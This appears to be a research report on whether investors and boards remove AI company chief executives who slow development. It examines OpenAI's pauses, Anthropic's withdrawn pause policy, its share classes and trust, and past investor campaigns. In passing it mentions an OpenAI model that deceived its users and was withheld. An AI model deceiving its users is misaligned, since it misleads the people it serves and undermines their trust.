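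The chief executive kept his job despite the doubts about him in the spring, which makes the case slightly better evidence of whether investors replace executives who slow development. Investors who already wanted to replace him had a successor in mind, and the pauses gave them a new grievance. If they thought OpenAI's other owners would also oppose caution, autumn was a good time to try to remove him. But the circumstances were about as favourable to a cautious chief executive as they are ever likely to be. The public was alarmed, rival leaders had just endorsed a slower pace, and OpenAI's own incidents had shown the need for repairs. Directors would also have taken a considerable risk by demanding the immediate release of a model that deceived its users.

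OpenAI also kept scaling. In November it published a record of how well its base models predict text, a common measure of progress in pretraining. METR, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated from these data that the models' prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Despite the cancelled release, investors could see that the company's underlying technology was improving faster than before.

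In their November 30 post, Altman and Brockman proposed that all leading developers prove their safeguards adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of the post, reports that OpenAI said its own pauses hurt its competitive position and argued that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to others. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted weeks at a time, while it was near the front of the field. Its directors have not yet had to decide whether to keep a chief executive who slows development for a year and loses the lead.

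## Anthropic: the dropped pause commitment and the control of its board

Anthropic once promised to accept a much longer pause than any OpenAI has made. From 2023, its policy was to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, and to stay paused until the safeguards caught up. The company withdrew that promise in February 2026. By November it also had a share structure under which outside shareholders could not remove Amodei even if they all wanted to. If investors prompted the withdrawal, they discouraged restraint without having to dismiss anyone, which is how the herding models predict such pressure would work.

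### The promise and its withdrawal

Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and set security and release measures for each level. Models at the time were at level 2. Level 3 was for models that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, for instance with a biological weapon, or that showed early signs of acting on their own. Anthropic committed to pause training, delay release or both if it became able to build models before it could meet the measures for their level.

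This promise applied whatever competitors did, but from the start Anthropic could amend the policy if its board approved, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses most of the directors. A later revision added that the company might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, because Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would be small.

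The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and stopping for lack of safeguards is now mostly a recommendation for the industry. The company itself promised to report regularly on its models' risks, publish a plan for its safety work, and try to match or exceed its rivals' precautions. It also kept a narrower commitment to delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while competitors raced ahead.

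If a new model could help amateurs make a dangerous virus and its safeguards needed six more months, the 2023 policy would have required Anthropic to wait or change the policy. Under the new policy, Anthropic has to consider waiting only if it thinks it is in the lead. Several companies with this policy could all carry on at once if each believed it was behind.

### Whether investors asked for the change

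No investor is publicly known to have asked Anthropic to drop the pause commitment. Anthropic was not short of money, because it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion earlier that month. But it wanted another round, and raised $65 billion in May.

Investors did have a formal way to press their views. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, explains that holders of voting preferred shares elected one director, Yasmin Razavi. Under an earlier version of the company's charter, certain decisions needed the approval of either that director or 61% of the board. Because 61% of a full board of seven is five votes, the trust's four directors could not have carried such a decision without another director's vote. A confidential agreement listed the decisions, and nothing suggests that the pause policy was among them.

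Kaplan cited competition as the reason for the February change, which makes investor influence very hard to detect. A founder who fears that a less careful company will win and a fund manager worried about the value of a stake would both want Anthropic to keep up, and both could give the same reason. The change is therefore weak evidence of investor pressure, and better evidence that even a company founded by people worried about AI will not commit to slowing down alone.

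Anthropic's leaders seem to have expected shareholders to pressure them later. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cites two people familiar with the plan who said the founders' extra votes were meant to help protect them from that pressure. The founders had no such votes in February, when Amodei gave up the pause commitment, so he was easier to remove then than in November, when he delayed a training run.

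### A restricted model and a rising valuation

Two months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic still kept Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, off general sale. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair important software. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, later confirmed that Mythos Preview was the first model to break through the institute's small simulated company network, which had only weak defences.

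Restricting access to Mythos Preview did not visibly hurt Anthropic's value. At the end of May, investors valued the company at $965 billion, about two and a half times the February figure. Its revenue was growing very fast over the same months, so nobody can tell what the valuation would have been if everyone could have bought the model. The restriction may even have helped, because investors could infer from it that Anthropic had a model too capable to sell in the ordinary way. Withholding a model that is ahead of everyone else's also advertises the company, whereas a year without training would not.

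### What Anthropic told the buyers of its shares

In the prospectus it filed on October 26, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but Mowshowitz found that the company mentioned such risks only briefly and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He thought Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

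By his reading, Anthropic ruled out slowing down alone, made recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan, and expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to achieve it. In his September essay, Amodei had given recursive self-improvement as a reason for slowing down. An investor who bought shares based on the prospectus could fairly complain if Amodei then stopped training for a year, since the company had described a race and its plan for winning it.

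Anthropic's finances also make a long stop harder. Citing an amended filing, Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. It had spent $5 billion on computing power rented at short notice. Its total computing commitments had reached $895.4 billion, which it would owe even if it trained nothing.

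In another amendment, on November 10, Anthropic announced that it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies if the company either observes or expects such acceleration. Anthropic said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Five days earlier METR, which had seen internal data, had estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*).

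The 2023 promise required a company to stop if it passed a dangerous threshold without the matching safeguards. By November, Anthropic could announce a threshold in a share prospectus and still go ahead with the sale. Three weeks later, Amodei chose to postpone pretraining, though he could have decided not to.

Investors were not put off. Anthropic had expected to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). On November 18 it set the price at $83 and raised the number of shares to 980 million (Anthropic, 2026). The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Trading began on the Nasdaq the next day under the symbol ANT. Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026) described it as the biggest initial public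 offering ever.

By the time the sale closed on November 20, the banks had used their option to buy more shares, bringing the total to 1.127 billion, according to Anthropic (2026). Those shares were worth about $93.5 billion. Anthropic expected to keep around $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private sale, and the shares ended that day at $88.91 (Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*).

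In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. A price above the expected range doesn't rule out such a discount, but it can't have been large enough to worry the sellers. Anthropic had also told buyers that it would keep up with its rivals. Amodei announced the six-week delay eleven days after trading began, when Anthropic already had the money. The share price rose that day, but nobody can know whether the same announcement in October would have lowered the offer price.

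### The statement against the company

On the day Anthropic set its share price, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce AI risks, published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The organisers criticised Anthropic for warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and cited its February decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist and AI safety campaigner Max Tegmark. The organisers counted over 1,000 signatures within a week.

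The prospectus, at least as Mowshowitz reads it, supports the first half of the complaint. Anthropic still argues, as Kaplan did in February, that pausing alone would leave the lead to less careful developers. This argument is strongest for a company that is behind. Anthropic was at or near the front in November, and its own policy still calls for a delay when it is in that position and the danger is significant enough. The six-week postponement that came twelve days after the statement partly answered the complaint, though Amodei did not present it that way and it would satisfy few of the signers.

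All of this pressure was for more caution, and it came from people who could not dismiss Amodei. Anthropic's public critics in November wanted him to go slower, much as those who resigned from OpenAI wanted Altman to.

### Who holds the votes

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out as follows.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Financial stake |
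|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, 49.9% of the general vote in all | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Generally none | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

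The founders' Class F stock is a single share, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock. Each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Together the co-founders own just under a tenth of the company. Lichtenberg calculates that they would still control the vote if they gave away 98% of their shares. Anthropic warned buyers that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any shareholder vote.

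The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve this arrangement. Investors who give up their power over a chief executive are probably not planning to use it soon. They may simply have expected to do well under the founders. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that, since 1980, technology companies that listed with more than one share class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those that listed with a single class trailed by 2.4 points.

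The general vote fills only three of the seven board seats. Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the trust chooses the other four directors and can remove them. Four votes are a majority, so the trust's directors could dismiss Amodei without the support of anyone the founders had chosen. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them with others who would agree.

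In early October the trust had only three directors in place: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The fourth, Jay Kreps, had resigned in May, and his seat was empty. The other directors were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and Razavi. According to loops, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust's directors would have had three of the six votes on a motion to dismiss Dario Amodei, and he would have kept his job unless he had to abstain or either Daniela Amodei or Razavi voted against him.

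The founders cannot overrule the trust alone, but Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that they can do so together with the employees. This is the main purpose of the employees' class of shares, which is otherwise minor. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the employees' stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Before the listing, the charter gave other shareholders no way to override the trust, and loops presumed that the unpublished trust agreement set out how to dissolve it. Anthropic had written in 2023 that sufficiently large majorities of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent.

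OpenAI's employees had to threaten to leave to reverse their board's decision in 2023. Anthropic's employees have a recognised role in such a dispute, so trustees would have to consider them before dismissing a popular chief executive.

### If Amodei stopped training for a year

Suppose Amodei announces that Anthropic will train no new frontier model for a year because the safeguards are not good enough. The share price halves, and nearly every outside shareholder wants him gone.

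The shareholders can sell their shares, which costs each co-founder about $10 billion on paper but doesn't remove anyone. They can also propose a resolution against him or vote against him as a director. Even if every Class A share were voted against him, including those the founders own, he would still win by 50.1% to 49.9%.

The shareholders' best chance is a disagreement among the seven founders. If no majority of the founders can agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. The shareholders therefore only need to prevent any four founders from agreeing, which could happen if three supported the halt, three opposed it and one could not decide. If 80% of the Class A votes then went against Amodei, so would 80% of the whole vote, and the shareholders could fill the three general seats and remove both Amodeis from the board. Dario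 Amodei would remain chief executive, however, because dismissing him would still require a decision by the board, where the trust's four directors would be a majority.

Shareholders could easily sue over a pause, but they would find it hard to win. At the offer price, about 24,000 shares would meet the $2 million minimum for suing over how the directors balanced the company's purposes. However, Delaware's test for such decisions is lenient, and a pause for safety fits Anthropic's stated purpose about as well as any decision could.

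Amodei would have to persuade the trustees. They have no money at stake, so a falling share price alone should not sway them. They might still conclude that a year's halt could bankrupt Anthropic or would be bad for humanity, for example because a less careful company would take the lead. If they and their directors reached either conclusion, they could dismiss him within days. His co-founders could then ask the employees to help them overrule the trust. The result would depend on whether the staff agreed with the halt, and they might not if their shares had just lost half their value.

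Suppliers and lenders have no vote but could make the halt expensive. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which a company with an ageing model might miss. Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment, has agreed to lend Anthropic money for its chip rent, and unpaid interest on those loans compounds at 9%. Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares in November, according to Zinner, so the halt would hurt it as a shareholder too.

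Anthropic could probably cover its losses for one year without new models, though. It had $131 billion on hand in October and about $117 billion more after the share sale, or roughly $248 billion. If its revenue fell to half the third-quarter level and its costs stayed the same, it would lose around $9 billion a quarter, or $36 billion over the year. But its costs will rise as more of the computing it has ordered becomes available, and its cash covers little more than a quarter of the $895.4 billion it has committed to spend. In a second or third year without new models, it would have to cancel contracts or ask investors for money. Those investors could demand a new chief executive as a condition, regardless of their voting power.

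So shareholders could not force Amodei out in the first year of a halt unless the trust agreed, and its few trustees have no obligation to investors. Otherwise, investors who wanted to remove him would have to wait until Anthropic needed cash.

### The case that the trust is weak

Critics mostly doubt that the trust would restrain Amodei if he went too fast. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic denied in the filing that the trustees have any authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees choose directors and give advice. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule giving the board the final decision on whether to release a dangerous model. He also called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts" on their character. Because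 the founders helped to pick the first trustees, he thought the trustees might either preserve the company's mission or prove less independent than they look.

Anthropic describes the trust as an independent body with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. At the time of the filing, one of its five seats was empty, and the four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. They are experienced, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety, and Mowshowitz called the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Narasimhan and Liddell, the two directors on the board's safety and risk committee, are not AI researchers either, according to the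 backgrounds given in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

The dropped pause commitment is the critics' best evidence. The policy required the board to consult the trust before changing it, so the trustees had a chance to defend the company's firmest promise to slow down, but the company still dropped it. The trustees, who have no financial stake, may have agreed with Kaplan that Anthropic should not stop alone. If they did, they will rarely make it stop.

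Anthropic declined to comment to Reuters on how it had arranged control of the company. In the filing, it called the co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and said it wanted to keep long-term flexibility in case circumstances changed. It also provided for the trust to lose its special share. Even if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained it, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

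A weak trust mostly helps a chief executive who wants to slow down. Trustees who are reluctant to interfere will probably not dismiss Amodei for a delay, just as they did not hold him to the pause commitment. His co-founders and staff could most easily stop him from slowing down, but many of them joined Anthropic because they worried about AI. He is therefore freer than almost any other chief executive to decide whether to slow down.

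His successors will have less protection. The Class F share disappears once the co-founders' joint company has had fewer than three of the seven co-founders in it for 90 days. Ordinary shareholders would then fill the three general seats, and the trust would keep its majority. Anthropic has planned for this by dividing the board into three groups that serve three-year terms, so shareholders could replace only some of the directors in any one year. A chief executive hired after that would have no block of votes and perhaps no loyal co-founders, and would keep the job only as long as the directors chosen by the trustees approved of the pace of development.

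## What investors have asked AI companies for

Anthropic's outside shareholders can't remove Amodei, but investors without the votes to dismiss a chief executive can still demand it in writing. They can also ask a company to spend less, move faster or take more care. No investor is known to have used a public letter or campaign to demand the removal of an AI chief executive for deliberately slowing development. Investors' public demands have mostly been about money, management and disclosure.

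### Stability AI's investors and Emad Mostaque

The clearest written demand for an AI chief executive's resignation came from Coatue, a New York hedge fund. In September 2022, Coatue and the venture firm Lightspeed led a $101 million investment in Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. The deal valued Stability at $1 billion, and Sri Viswanath, a Coatue partner, joined its board. By the end of January 2023, Viswanath had told the company it should replace its founder and chief executive, Emad Mostaque, according to *Inside the $1 billion love affair between Stability AI’s ‘complicated’ founder* (Mathews and Garfinkle, 2024).

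Mathews and Garfinkle could not confirm what first turned Viswanath against Mostaque, but they document many later problems. Former employees said Stability had no clear strategy and gave its models away. In June 2023, Forbes published allegations, which Mostaque denied, that he had exaggerated his credentials and Stability's partnerships. Lightspeed told Stability's leaders that it had been surprised by the company's cash position and that some recent figures did not match earlier discussions.

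On October 24, 2023, Coatue wrote to Stability's leaders, calling for Mostaque to step down and the company to pursue a sale. It also asked what Stability had paid Mostaque, his wife and two other colleagues, and asked that non-executive directors approve future bonuses. *Fresh off an Intel investment, Stability AI looks for buyers* (Bergen and Metz, 2023) reports that Coatue blamed Mostaque's leadership for several senior managers' departures and the company's weak finances. Stability was spending roughly $8 million a month and had earned $1.2 million in August. A spokesperson replied that Mostaque's leadership had been "instrumental to Stability's success".

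Coatue was worried about who ran Stability and whether the company would run out of money. None of these complaints was about caution, and Stability had been releasing models quickly.

Coatue could not force Mostaque out. He said he held a majority of the votes, and by then Viswanath and Lightspeed's representative no longer attended board meetings. But he resigned five months later, in March 2024, saying other chief executives would be better at expanding a business. In *Do shake-ups at 2 high-profile AI companies signal more to come?*, Kopytoff (2024) linked his exit to his battles with investors and the departure of many employees.

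Money probably mattered more than votes. The chip maker Intel had invested just under $50 million in Stability in October 2023, enough to cover about six months of the company's spending. Stability found some more money, but news of Coatue's letter made it harder for the company to make progress. A founder who slowed development at a company this short of cash could lose the job in much the same way, even with voting control.

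### Letters asking Meta and Alphabet to spend less

The best-known investor letters to large technology companies date from late 2022, when the companies' share prices had fallen sharply. In October, Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter Capital published a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive. Altimeter owned 2.5 million Meta shares, worth about $310 million at the time (Fortune, 2022).

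Gerstner wanted Meta to cut staff costs by at least 20%, reduce annual capital investment from $30 billion to $25 billion, and spend no more than $5 billion a year on the metaverse, Zuckerberg's project for shared virtual worlds. The Deep Dive's *Activist Investor To Meta* quotes him as saying that Altimeter had "no demands" beyond further discussion and that he believed in Meta's team. He called Meta's increased investment in AI "clearly well timed".

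Gerstner's proposed cut to capital investment might have left Meta with less computing power for AI, but he wanted to save money, not to make AI safer. His complaint of "too little urgency" was about as close as any of these letters came to asking a company to move faster. Meta was among the technology companies that announced major layoffs over the following months.

In November 2022, the London hedge fund TCI, which held about $6 billion of Alphabet's shares, wrote to Sundar Pichai. SiliconANGLE's *Activist investor TCI urges Alphabet to reduce costs* (2022) describes its main demands:

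- a profit margin of at least 40% in Google's core services
- more share buybacks, which were then running at $60 billion a year
- a cut of at least half in the losses of Other Bets, Alphabet's collection of experimental businesses, which TCI put at $6 billion a year.

Other Bets includes Waymo, which makes self-driving cars, so TCI wanted Alphabet to spend less on one use of AI. The Irish Times' *Investor TCI urges Alphabet to cut excessive head count and costs* (2022) reports that TCI also objected to high salaries and to staff numbers that had more than doubled since 2017.

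Pichai announced about 12,000 job cuts, or 6% of the workforce, on January 20, 2023. *Rishi Sunak's old hedge fund boss* (Chloe Taylor, 2023) reports that TCI's founder, Christopher Hohn, called this a step in the right direction in a letter dated the same day, but asked for a reduction of around 20%. Hohn was pressing for fewer staff and lower pay even though ChatGPT had come out less than two months earlier and Google had declared a "code red".

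*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, shows that Alphabet had followed little of TCI's programme by 2025. Google's core services did earn a margin of 40.7%, but Other Bets lost $7.5 billion, more than when TCI complained, and buybacks had fallen to $45.7 billion. Capital investment had nearly tripled in two years, to $91.4 billion. Pichai did roughly the opposite of what a $6 billion shareholder had asked and kept his job. He had the support of the founders' votes, and profits were rising.

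Investors who demand lower spending could help a chief executive who wants to slow development by buying less computing power. But the chief executive would probably have to justify the decision as a way to save money, and investors could withdraw their support once rivals' spending started to pay off.

Investors have rarely demanded faster AI development in a public letter. The calls to replace Tim Cook at Apple, for example, came from analysts at a research firm.

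### Shareholder votes on AI risk

Shareholders of listed American companies can also put resolutions to a vote at annual meetings. These shareholder proposals are usually requests, which a board may decline even if a majority supports them. The largest AI companies have faced a growing number of proposals about AI since 2024, almost all of which ask for reports or closer oversight.

Microsoft's shareholders rejected three proposals on AI risks in December 2024 (GeekWire). Amazon's shareholders rejected eight outside proposals in May 2025, including one on the company's AI practices (GeekWire). The next month, Alphabet's shareholders rejected requests to study AI's risks to free speech, public welfare and human rights (Bloomberg Law, *Alphabet Rejects Studying AI Risk on Human Rights, Free Speech*, 2025).

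Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, which advises shareholders on how to vote. Less popular requests brought the 2026 average down, such as a proposal for a worker-oriented AI council at Amazon, which received 0.001% support. Support for a report on the data used to train AI barely changed between 2025 and 2026 at either Alphabet or Meta, so the latest fall does not necessarily mean that shareholders became less worried.

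The table shows the main results from each company's latest meeting. The Meta estimates come from *Meta AGM Results*, by a newsletter writer who uses the name Mr. CorpGov, and the Microsoft figures come from GeekWire.

| Company and meeting | Request | Support | Estimate without insiders' votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on oversight of data used for AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
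| Alphabet, June 2026 | Make the audit committee responsible for AI oversight | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on water use and AI | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| Meta, 2026 | Report on oversight of data used for AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Meta, 2026 | Data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Amazon, 2026 | Report on how AI and data centres affect emissions targets | 18.4% | Not applicable |
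| Microsoft, December 2025 | Assess efforts to stop customers using AI and cloud services to violate human rights | Over 26% | Not applicable |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | More oversight of customer data used for AI | Over 13% | Not applicable |

The last column matters because founders at Alphabet and Meta hold shares with ten votes each. At Alphabet's 2026 meeting, shareholders cast about 12.37 billion votes on each proposal, 8.36 billion from insiders' Class B shares and 4.01 billion from everyone else. A proposal opposed by all the Class B votes could have won at most about 32%. The data proposal received 1.51 billion votes, which is 12.2% of the total but 37.6% of the votes outside Class B.

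These are estimates because Alphabet does not publish results by share class. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* assumes that insiders cast every Class B vote with the board. Mr. CorpGov likewise subtracts all of Zuckerberg's votes from the votes in opposition at Meta.

Every AI proposal in the table would have failed even without the insiders' votes. Most outside shareholders were unwilling to oppose the board over AI, although they will oppose a board to gain more power for themselves. By the same estimates, about 96% of them at Alphabet and 85% at Meta wanted every share to have one vote.

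The proposals also barely address the pace of development. The data proposal called for an annual report from Alphabet on the risks of "unethical or improper usage of external data", according to PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. The human rights proposal at Microsoft concerned how customers, including armed forces, use the company's technology. A shareholder could support both proposals and still want the companies to release new models as soon as possible.

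The audit committee proposal at Alphabet would have come closer to giving directors more control over AI development. It received little support, but some shareholders may have thought Alphabet had already done enough. The company had set up a risk and compliance committee in October 2025 and cited it when opposing the proposal.

Votes on directors are a more direct test of whether shareholders want a chief executive to go. Pichai won 98.8% of the vote as a director in June 2026, and an estimated 96.3% excluding Class B shares. Zuckerberg won 93.6%, or 79.4% excluding his own votes. Some outside shareholders voted against each man, but far fewer than half did.

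Microsoft's shareholders will vote again on the human rights proposal on December 8, 2026. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) puts the value of the shares held by the proposal's backers at more than $300 million, up from $80 million a year earlier.

Shareholders may find it harder to get such proposals onto the ballot in future. None of the seven proposals that Amazon tried to exclude in 2026 reached a vote, after the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, stopped reviewing such disputes. The regulator has since moved to end federal oversight of shareholder proposals, though Microsoft agreed to preserve its shareholders' right to make them through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*).

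### What investors have said about slowing down

Most of the investor statements that became public in 2025 and 2026 were not about whether AI companies should slow down, although investors had several obvious occasions to call for a slowdown or object to one.

In October 2025, the investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic after David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused it of seeking "regulatory capture" (Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Hoffman was supporting a company known for its warnings about AI, which is different from asking it to delay a model. In March 2026, Anthropic's investors disagreed about its dispute with the Pentagon, according to Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*. The dispute was not about the pace of development either, but the investors'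 disagreement shows that a company's investors may want different things from its chief executive.

In June, days after confidentially filing to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided that companies elsewhere agreed and someone could enforce the agreement (Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026)). This gave investors a better reason to object, but no large shareholder is known to have protested publicly. The conditions made it easier for shareholders to stay quiet, because Anthropic was not offering to fall behind its competitors.

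*How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic's Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley* (Weinberg) reported before the share sale that Amodei's leadership style frustrated some investors. Bill Gurley and Jason Calacanis, two early investors in Uber, mocked Anthropic's view of its own importance, and Calacanis accused the company of "delusions of grandeur" (NDTV's *"Anthropic Thinks It's Creating A God" Say Veteran Investors*). People who think a chief executive exaggerates the danger of AI would probably dislike a costly delay, but neither man called for Amodei's removal.

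The July letter that Stan described came from the companies' staff, and no comparable letter from investors has surfaced on either side of the question.

Large funds may stay quiet partly because they own shares in several competing companies. If one company slows and its customers move to another, a fund that owns both loses less than one that owns only the first. The fund that owns both also gains little by asking one company to slow alone, since the others could still cause the accident it fears. It has a stronger reason to support an industry-wide slowdown, but it would normally ask governments, rather than one company's board, for that.

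### Pressure that leaves no public record

Investors usually publish a letter when they need other people's help. Altimeter and TCI each owned a small part of a huge listed company whose founders controlled the vote, so publicity was one of the few ways they could pressure it. A venture investor with a board seat can call the chief executive. Publishing a complaint could also lower the value of the investor's shares and deter the next buyer.

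Private pressure can stay hidden for more than a year, as it did at Stability. Viswanath gave his opinion of Mostaque in January 2023, but Mathews and Garfinkle reported it only in March 2024, after Mostaque had resigned. Coatue's letter became public about five weeks after it was sent, because people who knew about it talked to reporters. If they hadn't, Mostaque might have appeared to leave because he was tired.

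Investors can also set conditions before investing. They usually start with a term sheet, a short and normally confidential summary of the proposed terms. The terms could provide half the money immediately and the rest only if a new model passes certain tests by a certain date. If the chief executive delayed the model past that date for safety, the company would lose the second payment, even if no one had demanded a resignation.

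Outsiders may not be able to tell what conditions an investor set, even after a leak. Two people familiar with Intel's investment in Stability told Bergen and Metz that it depended partly on Stability using Intel processors. Stability denied that its funding depended on any specific hardware.

An investor who refuses to invest leaves even less evidence. In 2023, Stability met several firms, including Altimeter, as it tried to raise money at a reported valuation of about $4 billion, but the round failed. Altimeter had explained its criticisms of Meta in an open letter, but it did not have to explain publicly why it did not back Stability. If investors turned down an AI company because its chief executive was too cautious, the company would have less to spend on computing and its models would fall behind. Its directors might later dismiss the chief executive for poor results, and their explanation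 would not mention the investors' original objection to caution.

Shareholders of Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft often complain in public, so the absence of public demands is better evidence about those companies than about OpenAI, or about Anthropic before November 2026. But it is weak evidence about how shareholders would react to a long delay, because none of those four companies has announced one for safety reasons. Anthropic's new shareholders have had only a few weeks to raise objections.

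## Executives in other industries who held back

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic are too recent to show what a long one would do to a chief executive's career. Years ago, several leaders in other industries held back from a boom or pursued a mission alongside profit, and it is now clear what happened to them and, in some cases, whether they were right. A few chosen cases can't establish how often such leaders are dismissed, but they show in some detail how these leaders lose or keep their jobs.

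### Tony Dye and the technology bubble

Tony Dye was the chief investment officer of Phillips & Drew, a London pension fund manager owned by the Swiss bank UBS. In 1995, when the FTSE 100 index of large British companies was approaching 4,000, he began to argue that shares were too expensive. By 1996 he was moving large sums of his clients' money into cash, and he later avoided internet companies, according to The Independent's *Tony Dye* (2008). A business associate told The Irish Times that Dye had also bet his own money on a fall in American shares (*Never Say Dye*).

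Pension funds compare their managers every quarter, so the poor returns from Dye's caution soon became public. In the year to September 1996, Phillips & Drew came last of 69 firms, and its five-year ranking fell from 17th to 44th, The Independent reported. Dye seemed about to be proved right during the Asian financial crisis of 1997, and again when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed in 1998. Both times, central banks cut interest rates and shares recovered. By the end of 1999, the firm's five-year returns on shares ranked last among 58 similar funds, according to *UBS Asset Management is trying to overcome a legacy of poor performance* (Blake, 2001).

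Clients were slow to leave because they respected the firm's long record and its managers' conviction, according to Euromoney's *Asset management*. But between 1999 and 2000, more than 50 British pension clients withdrew $12 billion. A Telegraph obituary, quoted in the blog post *Tony Dye RIP*, estimated that Dye's clients had missed £8.5 billion of gains and that the firm's funds had shrunk from £60 billion to less than £35 billion.

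On March 2, 2000, UBS announced that Dye was retiring at 52 and that it would merge Phillips & Drew with its American fund manager, Brinson Partners. CNNMoney's *UBS revamps asset arm* (2000) reported that clients had been seeking compensation for their pension funds' poor performance. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index peaked eight days after the announcement.

Accounts of Dye's exit differ. The Independent's obituary says the firm sacked him. Phillips & Drew's chairman, Crispian Collins, told Marshall, in *Cold comfort for Dr Doom*, that the firm would have liked to keep Dye in a senior role further from daily investing, but that he preferred the "front seat". Dye himself told Coggan (2005), in *Tony Dye*, that his departure was "partly voluntary, and partly I was pushed out". Khan Phillips, in a history of the firm's last years, wrote that UBS was tired of the lag and increasingly afraid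 of an exodus of investors. These accounts fit together if UBS took away the job Dye wanted and offered him one he didn't, which would amount to forcing him out.

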